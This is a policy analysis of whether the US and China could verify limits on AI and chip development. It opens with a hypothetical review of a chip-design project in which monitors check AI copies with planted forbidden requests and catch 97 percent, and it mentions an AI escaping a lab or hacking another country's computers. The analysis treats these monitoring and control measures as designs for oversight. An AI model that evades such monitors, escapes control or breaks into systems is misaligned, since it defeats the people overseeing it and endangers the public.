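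The panels reject the records because they leave 10 percent of the 21.6 million chip-hours unexplained. That is about 2.2 million chip-hours, enough to pass the 10²⁴ training limit three times. The panels also consider how much harm a leak would do. A chip that uses 10 percent less power would let a hidden site do 11 percent more work with the same electricity. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.3-fold a year, ordinary research would produce the same gain in about five months. The American panel considers the whole project acceptable. The Chinese panel accepts the risk of a leak but not the unexplained computing, so the application fails.

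The company applies again with 300 H100-equivalents and moves most of its simulations to ordinary processors. Even if it misused every AI chip for 90 days, it could reach only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit for a new training run. That much computing could still break the lower limit on further training of an existing model, but the company's records now leave only 65,000 chip-hours unexplained, which is just under that limit. The same record-keeping is therefore good enough for the smaller cluster. The company accepts a cap of 500 AI copies. These need about 50 chips, and the probes that monitor them need 10 more, which leaves 240 for simulation.

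The panels also change the prototype plan. The company may make one batch of test chips with the new memory connection but no circuits for multiplying matrices. The engineers can measure how much electricity the connection uses, but nobody can use the chips to train an AI.

To meet the interpretability requirement, the company shows that its model reasons in words and that its graders never saw this reasoning during training. Inspectors from both countries then plant 1,000 requests for forbidden work, and the monitors catch 970. The panels accept the 3 percent failure rate only because the AI also has no outside connection and a limited number of chips. The engineers replace the part of the layout they could not explain and formally verify the new version. This change gives up a tenth of the expected saving.

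Both panels approve the revised project for 90 days. Work will stop on day 45 unless both panels agree to continue. It will stop immediately if the monitors catch fewer than 95 percent of planted requests in a weekly test. The company will have to apply again before it makes a complete AI chip.

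## Whether the United States and China would accept joint inspection

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, warn each other about serious incidents and keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these arrangements provides for inspections of laboratories, data centres or chip factories.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May to restart official talks on AI. The previous talks were held in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). China seemed keener at first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement.

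Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI talks. They held the first session during trade negotiations in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in the Global Times article *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another session in November.

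*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's. That text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the arrangements as voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, with no means of verification or enforcement.

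Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

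The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI talks would take place on 27 November. There appears to be no public account of the session yet. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals from experts

In September, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals for preventing AI from causing a war. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people be allowed to authorise AI cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes forbidding AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, setting up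 a military hotline, and agreeing on a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

Neither government has publicly endorsed the measures that Reuters describes, and none of them involves inspections. Inspectors would have trouble checking these promises anyway, because a government could change its software as soon as they left.

The hotline might also be slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. She expects Chinese officials to wait for their leaders to settle on a response, which could take days. Staff at a jointly verified laboratory could not wait that long if an AI escaped, so the governments would have to agree in advance on what the staff could shut down without asking permission.

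Several experts interviewed by VOA expect the talks to produce little more than a system for notifying each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship between the two countries allows.

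*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", a more modest alternative to a joint deal. If each country reduced the risks at home, neither would have to admit foreign inspectors. That could prevent many accidents but would not reassure a government that suspected its rival of secretly designing better chips.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn AI safety goals into claims that another country could check. The team acknowledges that finding methods acceptable to both countries will require more research, tests and discussions with officials. Their work shows that some Chinese experts are willing to discuss verification publicly, though this is weak evidence about what their government would accept.

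Informal talks about nuclear sites provide better evidence. The two governments have discussed letting officials visit each other's nuclear facilities, including American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, which relays reporting by CNN. China raised the idea. The governments have not agreed to anything, and a visit would reveal much less than the permanent monitoring an AI agreement would need. But China's willingness to discuss visits suggests that foreign access to sensitive sites is possible.

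### Export controls limit only one side

The United States already restricts AI hardware, but only for China and certain other countries. In October 2022 it limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it extended the limits to more equipment, including some used to make chips below 16 nanometres, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

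Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips began renting them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A US rule released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

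Under export controls, unlike a mutual limit, American companies can keep improving their chips, and a Chinese company that designs a better one breaks no agreement. The United States enforces the controls through exporters and their customers, so it doesn't need China's consent or inspectors in Chinese laboratories. But it also gains no right to see what those laboratories are doing.

The controls slow China's access to good chips but also give it a stronger reason to make its own. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best foreign chip buys a domestic one instead, and the revenue helps fund the next design. Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued in December 2025 that American chip companies risked permanently losing the Chinese market as China developed alternatives, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

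China has since ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. He has an interest in claiming that the export controls work. China might also have pursued its own chips without the controls, since its latest five-year plan calls for leadership in science and technology.

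A mutual ban on chip research would therefore require China to give up its means of getting around the controls. China would presumably want the United States to relax them in return. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

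The controls could also discourage honest declarations. The American government now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A Chinese company that showed inspectors a full list of the chips it had used might give them evidence against its suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

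China publicly supports cooperation but avoids the question of inspection. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI and is willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Asked in November about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman said nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it would probably see a ban on better chips as a barrier if it let the United States keep its lead.

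Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that the two countries should continue practical cooperation while they compete. In the Chinese edition of the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), she writes that they should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. She observes that public attention before the May summit was mostly on tariffs, trade and semiconductors.

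The American government rejects a large role for international bodies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that talks with China must not drift towards "global governance". A deal between the two countries alone would suit him better than one run by the United Nations, particularly if each country governed its own companies, as Daniel Kokotajlo suggests. But China criticises exclusive arrangements of this kind, and might then have to defend one.

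### The leader and the follower

The hardest question is how an agreement would affect each country's position. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was at least a year ahead in AI and would not slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

His objection has some force for chip factories, because the country with the better chips has more to lose from inspection. China would worry instead that American inspectors would learn how well Chinese chips worked and could use that knowledge to tighten the export controls. Equipment that reports only whether a site complies could help with both problems, if it were ready.

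Even if inspectors revealed no secrets, the United States and China would still disagree about the limits themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American AI chip is four times as efficient as the best Chinese one, and that without an agreement American chips would improve 1.3-fold a year and Chinese chips 1.5-fold. The table shows how the chips would compare after five years, with the efficiency of today's best American chip set to 1.

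| Agreement | Best American chip | Best Chinese chip | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 1.9 | About 2-fold |
| Both countries stop improving their chips | 1 | 0.25 | 4-fold |
| Both may improve them up to today's American level | 1 | 1 | None |

If both countries stopped, China could not catch up and would end the five years further behind than it expected. A common ceiling would eliminate the United States' lead, because its engineers would have to wait while China's caught up. Either agreement would protect both countries from the danger of much faster chips, but the United States would prefer stopping and China would prefer the ceiling.

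A compromise could let China reach half the American level. The United States would then have the same twofold lead as without an agreement, so neither country would lose ground by signing. But this works only if both countries make the same forecast. If American officials thought that Chinese chips would improve just 1.3-fold a year, they would expect to keep a fourfold lead and would see no reason to let China catch up. McGuire makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

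China might also accept a limit of half the American level for five years but refuse it permanently. It has likewise resisted nuclear arms-control talks on the same terms as the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. By CNN's figures, China has roughly 600 warheads and the United States about 5,000. China might more easily accept an agreement that let its limit rise on a fixed schedule than MIRI's open-ended one. Plan A assumes the United States would keep its lead in compute and give up its lead in algorithms, but nobody knows whether either government would value compute and algorithms in a way that made this trade acceptable.

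High-risk biology research should cause less of this trouble. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither country gains if terrorists obtain a pathogen, so both could restrict the public's access to dangerous advice from AI without settling who is ahead. Inspecting each other's military laboratories would still be difficult.

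### Pressure or preparation

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Pressure could work by making the alternative to a deal worse for China. Suppose in the example that trade restrictions would mean Chinese chips improved 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. China would then expect to remain four times behind without an agreement, so it would no longer lose ground by halting chip research. Its leaders would still have to believe that the United States would carry out the threat and accept the harm to itself.

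China can retaliate against trade pressure. It responded to tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. At the September summit, the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. A country that signs under threat also has more reason to cheat, so an agreement reached this way would need stricter inspections. Trade pressure may be better at getting China to negotiate than at sustaining an agreement for decades.

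Governments could instead develop verification technology now, before they agree on what to limit. Amodo, which favours this, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Developing the technology doesn't require either country to give up a lead, and it could save years if a serious accident made both governments want a deal.

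China may not trust equipment that the United States has developed alone. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss research on verification that both countries could trust. This research would also show whether the governments could agree on who may enter a building and what they may take out, before either had anything important to lose.

Companies could begin by sharing less sensitive information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests publishing general technical data on how AI capabilities depend on compute, data and model design. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably know most of this already, so publishing it would be unlikely to change the balance between them. This argument would not apply to the details of chip manufacturing, where the leading companies know much more than their rivals.

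Political attitudes could also change faster than the technology. In September, Trump insisted the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant domestic rules or only the understanding on military AI, neither of which would require him to admit Chinese inspectors.
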